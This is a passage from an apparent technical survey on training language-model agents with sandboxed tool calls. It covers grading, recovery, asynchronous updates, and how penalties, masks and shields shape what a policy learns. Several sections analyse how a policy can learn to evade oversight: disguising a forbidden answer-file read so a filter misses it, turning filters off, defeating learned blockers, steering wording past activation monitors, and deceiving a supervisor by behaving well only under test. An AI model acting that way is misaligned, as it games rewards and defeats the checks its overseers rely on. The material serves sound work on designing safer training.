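It doesn't cover the extraction of the patch from the model's sandbox. Some task images contain edits that conflict with the extracted patch. When this happens, the grader undoes those edits and tries to apply the patch again, as it did in 165 of 640 gradings in a short validation run. A patch that still doesn't apply scores zero, so without the second attempt the policy would probably have received zeros because of defects in the images.

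The grading pod also needs protection from other programs. In another live check, an unrelated pod could run commands in Sandman's sandboxes. With the same access to a grading pod, it could have changed the reward. Every command now requires a secret token specific to the sandbox.

These measures make rewards more trustworthy, but there is no evidence yet that they improve learning. Yan and colleagues compared six pairs of training runs. One run in each pair used task tests, access tokens and reused grading pods, and these runs scored 2.3 percentage points lower on new tasks (95% interval −4.2 to −0.4). Their grading pods were often in short supply, and the task tests had removed three training tasks, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

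### Recovering a rollout after a failure

Quarantining a rollout discards the work already done on it. Zhou and colleagues measured a median rollout time of 460.8 seconds, and a crash near the end wastes nearly all of that time. Their system, Belayer, periodically saves a rollout's state so that the rollout can resume after an infrastructure failure.

A saved state consists of the model's context, the sandbox's files and its running processes, which must all come from the same moment between two actions. If the files were newer than the context, the model would find changes it had no record of making. Belayer pauses the container and copies the files and processes while the model is writing its next response and the sandbox is idle. The saved state becomes usable only once both copies are complete.

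After a crash, Belayer creates a new container, restores the files and then the processes, and reloads the matching context. The policy then generates new actions. Belayer doesn't rerun the old ones, because that could repeat their effects. Belayer recovered from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the baseline.

The guarantee covers only what is inside the container and assumes that the sandbox prevents the model's code from changing anything outside. If the network limit were missing and a script had sent a message, the context would be restored to a point before the message, but the recipient would still have it. Reliable recovery therefore depends on step 1.

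The group comparison also depends on recovery in step 6. Suppose a script uses so much memory that it crashes its sandbox half the time, and the software restores the rollout after the first crash. The second attempt raises the share of rollouts in which the script finishes from 50% to 75%, so the group comparison makes the script look more reliable than it is. The software should restore a rollout only if the policy didn't cause the failure.

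### When updates continue during rollouts

Pu and colleagues update the policy once per batch, after every rollout has finished, so steps 1 to 8 are complete for the whole batch before the update. Many systems are asynchronous. In the training runs that use Sandman, for example, the trainer updates the policy from completed, graded groups while other rollouts are still running.

The checks then have to follow this order within each group separately. A group is ready when every rollout in it has a complete record, any failure has been attributed, and each rollout has been either given a reward or quarantined. Some records arrive after the last tool call, so Song, Bai and colleagues wait for them to settle.

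One slow rollout delays its whole group, and the policy keeps changing while the group waits. Liu and colleagues discard a whole group once it is too many updates old. In one run with a cap of four updates, an overloaded machine slowed some rollouts so much that 27 were discarded per update. Spreading the load more evenly reduced this to 0.8. Discarding old groups also selects among tasks, because those that need long rollouts are more likely to lose their data.

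The hardest case is a violation found only after the update. Suppose an hourly audit of memory use finds the 40 GB script. In Liu and colleagues' run, an update took 11.6 minutes after the load was spread more evenly, so the trainer could have made five more updates before the audit. At 128 rollouts per update, a batch size they also used, those updates would have trained on 640 rollouts, many of them sampled from a policy that the script had already influenced.

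If the audit finishes before the update, the software only has to quarantine the rollout and recompute its group's advantages. Developers can make this more likely by holding each batch until the audit is complete, but the data get older in the meantime. In the run with a cap of four updates, a tenth of the rollouts were already at least 3.1 updates old after the load was spread more evenly. Holding every batch for one more update would have pushed roughly that tenth past the cap.

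It therefore makes sense to hold a batch only for quick checks. Exit status and peak memory are available when a call ends, and network logs usually arrive within seconds. A slower audit, such as a review of whole transcripts, can run while training continues if developers can return to an earlier version of the policy.

Engineers can't simply subtract a bad rollout once it has been used in a policy update, because later updates started from weights that it had changed. The optimizer, the part of the trainer that sets the size of each weight change, also keeps running averages that include the rollout's effect. Zhou and colleagues save the model's weights and the optimizer's state after every training step so that training can resume after a crash. The same checkpoints would let them restore the last version before the violation.

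One bad rollout among 128 may not justify losing an hour of training, but a missing cap on a machine that served hundreds of rollouts probably does, and so does a behaviour that becomes more common from one update to the next. In the run where look-ups of the known fix rose from about 5% to 99% of rollouts within 190 steps, each further step would have increased the amount of training lost by going back.

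After restoring the weights, the software must also remove any rollouts from the discarded versions that are still in the queue. The list of training tasks may have changed too. Liu and colleagues retire a task the first time all eight rollouts in a group solve it. If a missing limit let all eight succeed, their equal rewards would leave the weights unchanged, but the task would disappear from training, and restoring an old model checkpoint would not bring it back.

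## What the theory says a policy learns from blocked actions

After a rollout passes its checks, the trainer must decide how to handle any blocked calls in it. It can train on them unchanged, subtract a penalty, rewrite them, or leave out the rollout, and the policy learns something different in each case. Most of the theory on this comes from research on robots and small simulated worlds, where software overrides unsafe actions. That research doesn't cover language models, so applying it to tool calls takes some inference.

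### The gradient with a sandbox in the loop

Write hₜ for everything in the model's context before call t, and sₜ for the state of the sandbox, meaning its files, packages and running processes. The policy writes the call aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). A rule φ then allows the call (φ = 1) or refuses it (φ = 0). The sandbox returns a result yₜ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability

P(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P_run(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) if φ = 1, and P_refuse(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) if φ = 0

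After a refusal, yₜ is an error message and the sandbox's state stays the same. For a given task, the probability of a whole rollout τ is the product

p(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Training tries to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ) ] = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

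In the last step, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the sandbox's terms drop out because they don't contain the model's weights. The rule φ is in those terms, so nobody has to differentiate it, whether it is a fixed list of modules or a timeout that depends on how busy the machine is. For a refused call, the gradient uses the probability the policy gave to writing the call, even though the call never ran.

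This derivation fails if the sandbox's decision depends directly on the weights, for example if a monitor blocks calls based on the model's internal activations. P would then change with the weights too, and the standard update would leave out the term for that change.

In the counting task, the forbidden import received an advantage of 1.73 because its rollout happened to succeed. Over many rollouts, this kind of luck averages out. The mean advantage of a call is the average reward of rollouts that contain it, minus the average reward of all rollouts from the same point. Suppose 10% of the rollouts try the import, and 20% of those succeed, compared with 25% of the others. The overall success rate is 24.5%, so the import has a mean advantage of −0.045 and the alternatives have a mean advantage of +0.005.

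The update therefore discourages a refused call only as much as the call reduces the chance of success. If a refusal only wastes one turn out of eight, that reduction may be very small. If the call doesn't reduce the chance of success at all, its mean advantage is zero and the update doesn't discourage it on average.

### If the sandbox runs something else

In control problems, software often replaces an unsafe action instead of refusing it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that this amounts to changing the environment. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, replacement changes it to

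T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if φ(s, a) = 1, and Σ_ã π_r(ã | s) T(s, ã, s′) otherwise

Here π_r is the rule that picks the replacement ã, and the reward function changes in the same way. As long as π_r doesn't depend on the weights, the gradient above still holds, and it still uses the action the policy chose.

An invented example shows what happens if the trainer uses the executed action instead. As in the earlier example, a sandbox cuts requests for 5,000 rows to 100. Any request solves the task, and the mean reward is 0.6, so the advantage is 0.4 with a request and −0.6 without one. The last two columns show how often each call appears in the record, multiplied by its advantage.

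| What the policy writes | Probability | Reward | Record holds the written call | Record holds the executed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for 5,000 rows | 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Request for 100 rows | 0.1 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| No request | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

When the record contains the executed call, the smaller request gets all the credit. Both requests earn a reward of 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. The preference comes entirely from a mismatch in the data, where the smaller request appears in 60% of the rollouts although the policy wrote it in only 10%. A developer might still welcome the preference, since the rules permit only the smaller request.

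### Four ways to record an overridden action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records that a trainer can learn from after an override. All four contain the real next state and basic reward that followed the executed action. The last column is an inference, because their paper covers only control tasks.

| Record | Contents in a control task | Equivalent for a refused tool call |
|---|---|---|
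| Naive | The action the policy chose, with the reward for the executed one | The call as written, the error message and the usual reward |
| Adaption penalty | The same, with a penalty added to the reward | The same, minus an amount for the refusal |
| Safe action | The executed action and its reward | An invented or empty call, because nothing ran |
| Both | The adaption-penalty and safe-action records together | The penalised call and the invented or empty one |

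The right record depends on the learning method. On-policy methods, such as GRPO in its basic form, assume that the current policy produced the training data. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that something else chose. The naive record suits on-policy learning because it contains the policy's own action. The safe-action record pairs the reward with the action that was executed, but the policy didn't choose that action, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend this record only for off-policy methods. They recommend the adaption penalty where possible, partly because it did best in their experiments.

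The safe-action record is even less suitable when the sandbox refuses a tool call. Control researchers usually count "taking no action" as an action, so a developer could record an empty call as the executed one. The record would then show the model writing nothing and receiving an error about a forbidden import. Training on it would change the probability of empty calls, which the policy hardly ever writes, but wouldn't directly change the probability of the import.

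The derivation applies to both the naive and penalised records. R(τ) can be any function of the rollout, so a reward that subtracts 0.1 per refusal has an ordinary policy gradient. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unsettled whether overridden actions in general require a correction to the gradient. They cite Gros and colleagues, who argue that a correction is needed when software replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the trainer records a refused call as the model wrote it, no correction seems necessary, because the error message is the environment's response to that call.

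### Leaving blocked rollouts out

Developers may want to discard rollouts with blocked calls because they see nothing in them worth imitating. The following calculation is original and uses invented numbers. In a group of eight rollouts, the sandbox blocks a call in two and ends them with a reward of 0. The other six are honest attempts, and two of them succeed with a reward of 1.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while four fail without being blocked and two are blocked, all earning 0. If the trainer keeps all eight, the mean reward is 0.25. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the other six rollouts has −0.25. The advantages of the six unblocked rollouts add up to 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, and those of the two blocked rollouts add up to −0.5. If the trainer discards the blocked rollouts first, the mean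 of the remaining six is about 0.33. Each success then has an advantage of about 0.67 and each failure about −0.33, so the advantages of the unblocked rollouts add up to zero.

These sums determine whether blocked calls become more or less likely. Let q be the probability that the policy makes the blocked call, and u its logit, the number that the network converts into that probability by q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). The update changes u in proportion to

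(1 − q) × (sum of blocked advantages) − q × (sum of honest advantages)

Two of the eight rollouts contain the blocked call, so take q to be 0.25.

| Treatment of the blocked rollouts | Honest sum | Blocked sum | Change in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with reward 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Counted in the mean but left out of the loss | 0.5 | No contribution | −0.125 |
| Discarded before the mean | 0 | No contribution | 0 |

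In the last row, the policy still learns which honest attempts work better, but it has no reason to make fewer blocked calls. In the middle row, training discourages blocked calls, but only a quarter as strongly as when the trainer keeps the rollouts that contain them. The effect is just as weak if the trainer keeps those rollouts but sets the loss mask to zero on the blocked calls alone.

Discarding can also make blocked calls more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, everything else earns −1, and the trainer subtracts no baseline. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The average change in u per rollout is

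q(1 − q) × (average score of blocked calls − average score of honest attempts)

A discarded rollout contributes nothing, so discarding it has the same effect as scoring it 0. With q at 0.25, the change is 0.1875 × (0 + 0.6) = +0.11, and the policy becomes more likely to make blocked calls. If the trainer keeps the blocked rollouts and scores them −1, the change is 0.1875 × (−1 + 0.6) = −0.075, and the policy becomes less likely to make those calls.

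Under this reward scheme, the effect reverses once honest attempts succeed more than half the time. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks and early in training, when the policy is also likely to write many calls that the sandbox blocks.

### Learning to respond to a limit or to ignore it

A policy that earns more by avoiding blocked calls might also earn more by avoiding the checks. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies when a learning algorithm creates such an incentive. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one component, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual description of an environment. This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals π(a | s). If only certain actions are permitted, P_A is zero for the forbidden ones, and the probabilities of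 the rest are scaled up to sum to 1.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action the policy chose this time, so the model can cover a supervisor who first tests how the policy behaves elsewhere, or one who inspects the activations of a neural network.

In an ordinary environment, several common objectives lead to the same best policy. With modified actions, they can lead to different ones. The simplest objective is to maximise reward, as evolution strategies do by trying out many policies and keeping the ones that score well. This finds the best policy for the environment with the modification in place, and Langlois and Everitt identify two ways in which such a policy can protect its reward:

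- It can steer towards states in which the modification is less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. They call the reason to do this an adversarial state incentive.
- It can choose its actions, or even its internal structure, so that the modification isn't triggered. This is an adversarial policy incentive.

Q-learning, an off-policy method, works towards Bellman optimality instead. It estimates a value for every action in every state by solving

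Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so its solution is the same as if nobody interfered. The algorithm learns an action's value from the occasions on which that action was executed, and assumes that the policy will be free to take the best action at the next step. The resulting policy has neither of the two incentives, but it also goes on choosing actions that a supervisor overrides.

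An example from the paper shows how far the two objectives can diverge. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, makes the agent abort with a penalty of 3. The environment reverses the agent's first choice 10% of the time.

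| Algorithm | Behaviour after training | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. The expected rewards follow from the rules of the example. The evolution strategy earns the most because its policy deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

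### Where policy gradients fall

Language models usually learn by policy gradients, which Langlois and Everitt cover only in an appendix. They tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a problem in which the modification favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, the lowest of the five algorithms, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt write that REINFORCE behaves differently from every other algorithm they analysed, and they leave a precise description to future work.

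Their paper therefore doesn't settle the matter for language models, but the derivation above suggests an answer. If the sandbox's decision depends only on the written call and the sandbox's state, the gradient is the exact gradient of the reward under the sandbox's limits, so policy-gradient training works to maximise that reward. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that when the learner observes its original action rather than the modified one, the modification can count as part of the environment, and even Q-learning then learns to take it into account. Tool-call records normally meet this condition because they contain the call as the model wrote it.

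Both incentives would then apply to tool calls. A policy could earn more by writing a forbidden command in a form the filter doesn't recognise, or by changing a setting that turns the filter off. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

It is less clear what a policy learns from a monitor that reads activations. The standard update omits the term that would directly reward changing the activations, which is presumably why REINFORCE can fall so far short of the best reward. But the text the model writes before each call also affects the activations. If some wordings precede calls that the monitor allows, and those rollouts score well, the update makes those wordings more likely. Omitting the term therefore weakens the incentive to evade the monitor but does not remove it.

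Switching to an algorithm that ignores the limits would not solve the problem. The proof that Q-learning ignores modifications requires every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. A call that the sandbox always refuses is never executed, so there is no data on the reward it would have produced. A policy that did ignore the limits would also waste turns on calls that can't run.

### Interruptions that the policy should not learn from

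Some blocks depend on circumstances that will be different when the model is in use, such as an overloaded server or a person who stops a rollout to inspect it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to keep such events from affecting what an agent learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. This lowers the average reward for an outside job to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outside work more important.

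The same could happen with a web tool. Suppose a policy solves 90% of its tasks with the tool and 60% without it. If a faulty proxy ends half of the rollouts that use the tool, the success rate with the tool drops to 45%, and training steers the policy away from the better method.

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy. With h for the history so far, the agent follows

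INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here I(h), a number from 0 to 1, indicates whether the agent should be interrupted after history h, θ limits how often the interruption takes effect, and π_INT is the behaviour that the interruption imposes. A policy is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning provably has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, an on-policy method that learns from the action the agent takes next, does not have it, but a simple change to the algorithm makes it safely interruptible.

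Langlois and Everitt show that on-policy methods can ignore interruptions too, so the division between on-policy and off-policy isn't a reliable way to tell which methods do. They found an on-policy version of Sarsa that ignores modifications because it uses an action sampled from the unmodified policy to predict the future.

Two parts of this theory fit tool calls poorly. First, Orseau and Armstrong have to keep the interruption probability θ below 1 for most of training, letting it approach 1 only in the limit, because certain interruption can prevent the agent from exploring enough. An import ban, however, applies every time. Second, they make the interruption look like the agent's own choice, whereas a refused call returns an error message that the model reads. A language model would therefore normally learn from a refusal as part of the task.

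That is appropriate for an import ban that will also apply in the finished product, because the policy should learn to work within it. It is harmful when the proxy is faulty, in which case the developers can repair the proxy or quarantine the rollouts it ended. Discarding rollouts because of how they ended also has risks. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

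### Shields

A shield is software between the policy and the environment that lets only safe actions through. Krasowski and colleagues describe one of the earliest designs, by Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent proposes several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first one it can verify as safe. If none qualifies, the shield picks a safe action at random.

The guarantee holds only if the checking rule φ never approves an unsafe action and every approved action leaves at least one safe action available. The rule may reject some safe actions. Proving that φ meets these conditions requires a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. Researchers can write such a model for a pendulum but not for arbitrary Python programs, so the text filters described earlier don't qualify as shields in this strict sense.

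A rule in the kernel comes closer, because it checks a simple operation, such as opening a file, when the program attempts it. Refusing the operation also provides an easy fallback, since doing nothing is usually safe. (It isn't always. If an earlier call left a program running that is filling the disk, refusing later calls won't stop it.)

Another type of shield executes the nearest safe action instead of a random one. That works for a motor, where a slightly lower speed has a slightly different effect. But programs have no useful measure of distance between them, because changing one character in a file path can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one.

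### Action masking and free text

Action masking removes forbidden actions from the policy's choices before it chooses. (It has nothing to do with the loss mask.) The masked policy is

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to allowed actions. In practice, software sets the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity before converting the logits to probabilities. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, give an example with three actions whose logits are all 1. Each has a probability of one third. If the mask forbids the third action, the other two get one half each.

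The trainer also has to use the masked probabilities. If the masked policy sampled an action with probability one half but the trainer computed one third, the correction for mismatched probabilities would wrongly scale that action's loss by 0.67.

Masking saves time compared with penalties, because a policy that learns from penalties has to try invalid actions before it can learn to avoid them. But Stappert and colleagues also warn that an overly strict mask can rule out the best actions. A masked policy also gets no direct training signal about the forbidden action. Suppose training changes the three logits in the example to 2, 0 and 1. The forbidden third action still has a probability of zero with the mask, but would have a probability of 24% if the mask were removed. A model trained behind a mask may therefore need the same mask when it is in use.

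Masking is simple when the software can list the actions, as in a board game or a scheduling problem. It checks each action in turn, so the computation grows with the number of actions. But a tool call is free text, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁰³ possible 20-token calls, far too many to check.

Software can instead mask one token at a time, as Su and Wen do to enforce their response format. This works for rules about form. For example, after the word "import", a mask could allow only tokens that continue the name of a permitted module. Masking works badly for rules about behaviour, because the tokens that make a program harmful may seem harmless when the model writes them. A script can assemble a forbidden module's name from two harmless strings without any single token breaking the rule.

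Token masks also change the policy's choices in a way that whole-call masks don't. Suppose a policy begins a call with "import" half the time and with "print" the other half. After "import", it writes `urllib` 90% of the time and `json` 10%. A mask over whole calls would remove the `urllib` calls and scale up the rest, so about 9% of calls would import `json`. A token mask acts only after the policy has written "import", when `json` is the only option left. Half of all calls would then import `json`, compared with 5% without a mask.

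A developer can reproduce the effect of a whole-call mask by having the model write new calls until one passes the checker. The accepted calls then follow π_m exactly. Their log-probability is log π − log Z, and if their advantages average zero, the Z term has no effect on the average update. The trainer can then discard the refused attempts and still get the correct gradient, but only for a policy that will always run with this filter and these retries.

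This also explains the zero in the group of eight. Discarding the blocked rollouts trained the policy as if software would always intercept the blocked call and let the model try again. That training suits a product that does the same, but not one that counts a refused call against a limited number of turns.

### Whether to penalise blocked calls

The main argument for a penalty is that an ordinary reward may hardly discourage refused calls. In the earlier example, the mean advantage was only −0.045, and a penalty of 0.1 per refusal would triple that to −0.135. The penalty also lets the policy learn from groups in which every rollout fails, which it otherwise could not do.

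That signal can be much stronger than the developers intend. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail and one of them is penalized for a refused call, so the rewards are seven zeros and −0.1. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −2.65 for the rollout with the refusal and 0.38 for each of the others. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the penalty's size. The update would strongly discourage everything in the penalized rollout and reinforce the other seven failures. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.09 and 0.01 and would scale with the penalty.

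A penalty can also teach the policy to avoid a useful tool. Suppose the tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, but 30% of the rollouts that use it contain one refusal. With a penalty of 0.5, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 with the tool and 0.50 without it, so the policy does better without the tool even if most of the refusals were mistakes by the filter. Using the tool gives a higher average reward only if the penalty is below about 0.33.

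The other danger is that the penalty applies to getting caught, not to the forbidden behaviour. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, while reading an answer file always succeeds unless a filter blocks it. A blocked rollout continues and has the usual 20% chance of success. The filter catches 80% of plain attempts to read the file but only 10% of disguised ones.

| Behaviour | Mean reward without a penalty | Mean reward with a penalty of 0.5 |
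|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain read | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Disguised read | 0.92 | 0.87 |

With the penalty, the plain read earns less than an honest attempt, but the disguised read still earns by far the most. The penalty also widens the gap between the two reads from 0.56 to 0.91, which strengthens the incentive to disguise the read. A policy that has learned to do so may appear in the log to have stopped reading the file.

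A penalty might still help if it makes all attempts to read the file rare before the policy writes a disguised one. The theory doesn't predict whether this will happen, which depends on what the policy samples. Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty improved training in their two control tasks, but warn that reward hacking could make it fail in other environments. The safety check in their tasks was reliable by design, so the agents couldn't learn to get past it.

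The answer file is safer behind a kernel rule that blocks every form of the read. Trying to read the file then earns no more than honestly attempting the task, even without a penalty, so the policy gains nothing by disguising the read. A small penalty can still be useful for discouraging wasted turns if the rule rarely blocks legitimate calls and the reward isn't divided by the group's standard deviation.

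## Experiments that compare ways of training on blocked actions

The theory predicts the direction of a policy's change but not its size. Researchers have measured some of these effects in the kinds of small control tasks and games that predate language-model agents. In those tasks, an action is either a few numbers or a choice from a list, and software can check it reliably. The evidence from language models is newer, and it is weaker because most training runs change several things at once.

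### Overriding the actions of a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady against random disturbances. For each task, they calculated in advance a set of states from which some safe action always exists. The software allowed only actions that were certain to keep the system inside that set. They tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The differences were clearer in the quadrotor task.

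When an agent chose an unsafe action, the software either replaced it with a random safe action or moved it to the nearest safe one (projection). Other agents had an action mask, which let them choose only safe actions. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the highest reward and relied least on the safety check. None of the protected agents broke a safety rule.

The average combines very different results from different algorithms. The next table gives the mean reward of trained agents over 30 test flights. Values closer to zero are better. PPO is an on-policy method closely related to GRPO, and TD3 is an off-policy method. The discrete version of PPO picks from a list of actions, while the continuous version outputs numbers.

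| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |

Each of the three protections does best with one of these algorithms. Masking was also at a disadvantage in the continuous versions, because no general method existed and the researchers had to devise a simple one that works only for box-shaped sets of safe actions. Without protection, discrete PPO still learned to fly safely, while continuous PPO and TD3 had violation rates of 94% and 95%.

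For tool calls, the more useful result concerns what the trainer records after an override. The previous section described the four options. For random replacement, the test flights gave these rewards, with the share of actions that the software had to override in brackets:

| Record | PPO, discrete | PPO, continuous | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.13 (2%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Adaption penalty | −0.11 (0%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) |
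| Safe action | −0.42 (82%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Both | −0.38 (32%) | −0.36 (41%) | −0.21 (6%) |

Both versions of PPO still proposed unsafe actions more than 80% of the time after training with the safe-action record, as the theory predicts for on-policy methods. TD3, which is off-policy, did slightly better with this record than with the others. Since GRPO is also on-policy, the PPO result is a good reason not to replace a refused call in the training data with an empty or corrected one.

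Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The researchers left the penalty out of the rewards they reported, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the gain varied by algorithm. With discrete PPO, the improvement from −0.13 to −0.11 is much smaller than the variation between test flights, and TD3 did slightly worse with the penalty.

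The agent also didn't always fly better when fewer of its actions were overridden. In another version, the software replaced unsafe actions with those of a fixed emergency controller. Adding the penalty to continuous PPO cut the share of overridden actions from 27% to 8%, but the reward also fell, from −0.27 to −0.31. With discrete PPO, the penalty cut the share from 41% to 1%, and the reward rose from −0.34 to −0.19. An experiment on tool calls would therefore have to report task success as well as the number of refusals.

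### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

The drone experiments used a constant penalty. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares masking with penalties of four sizes in a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns 1 point for harvesting each resource and another for bringing it to a base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. Each order specifies a unit, an action and details such as a direction.

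Most possible orders are invalid because they are for a square that doesn't contain one of the agent's units. The agent usually has two units, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 by 24 map. The mask removes invalid units and attack targets from the choices but doesn't check the other details of an order, so a masked agent can still give some invalid orders.

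The researchers trained every agent with PPO for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four seeds. The table's penalty column shows the best result from penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid order.

| Map | Random choices that name a valid unit | Best score with a penalty | Score with a mask | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
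| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, the agents scored 30.25 without a penalty, 40 with a penalty of 0.01, 30 with 0.1 and 0 with 1. None of the penalties worked on the larger maps. On the 10 by 10 map, masked agents found their first reward after about 250 steps, while the other agents needed roughly 7,900 to 17,200.

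The penalty taught the agents to follow the rule. On the 10 by 10 map, agents without a penalty chose an invalid unit about 193 times per game. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 never chose one, but they still harvested almost nothing. An agent can avoid invalid orders by giving valid orders that achieve nothing, much as a language model could stop using a tool to avoid having its calls refused.

The danger is probably smaller for language models than this failure suggests. The game agents began with random orders and had to find a valid one by luck. A pretrained model writes many working tool calls before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't have to go through hundreds of refusals before its first success. The sensitivity to penalty size is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on a random start.

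Agents trained with a mask kept only part of their skill when it was removed. On the largest map, they gave about 151 orders per game, out of a maximum of 200, to invalid units, and their score fell by more than half. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, so they had learned something useful about which units to choose.

The agents trained with a mask hadn't learned the rule itself, because a mask removes the direct training signal about forbidden actions. In an example from the paper, a policy picks one of four equally likely actions and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the chosen action's logit in proportion to 0.75 and each of the others in proportion to −0.25. If a mask forbids one of the other actions, these values become 0.67 for the chosen action, −0.33 for each of the two remaining permitted actions and 0 for the forbidden one. Developers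 who block certain tokens during training should therefore test the model without the mask if the finished product won't have one.

Huang and Ontañón also tested the mistake described earlier, in which the trainer uses the unmasked probabilities. On the largest map, agents trained this way needed 49% of the training steps to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking, and their policy changed much more from one update to the next. Their final scores were still similar to those from correct masking on three of the four maps, and higher on the smallest one. Developers who look only at the final score can therefore miss a mismatch between the recorded and actual probabilities.

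Whether a mask helps also depends on what it forbids. Stappert and colleagues used masks to make agents follow human rules of thumb in three planning problems. In one, an agent managing peak electricity demand could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, and it never learned to do this well without a mask. Masks also improved a schedule for painting cars. But masks based on suboptimal rules of thumb could lower performance.

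### People as the safety check

In the drone and game experiments, the researchers could write down what was forbidden. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied tasks in which a person decides instead. A human watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second model to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

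The system needed four hours of human supervision. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, it prevented all of them without affecting how well the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent kept causing catastrophes because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. This is a particular risk for rare events, because an agent that has learned to avoid them stops producing examples of them and may then forget how to avoid them. A separate blocker doesn't have this problem as long as later training leaves it unchanged.

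The method worked less well where catastrophes were harder to recognise. Saunders and colleagues estimated that more complex environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. The volume of tool calls would add to that labour. In the AppWorld run described earlier, the policy took about 122,000 turns per update. A person who judged one turn per second for four hours would get through 14,400, or 12% of one update. The policy can also learn to defeat a learned blocker (see the previous section).

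Later work on robots uses human interventions as training data too. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives a negative reward when a person steps in, and learns off-policy from the result. It doesn't need the person's correction to be close to optimal. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections and trains on them. RLIF's negative reward is closer to what a sandbox can provide, because a refusal indicates that something was wrong but doesn't include a better action to copy.

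### Filtering rollouts from language models

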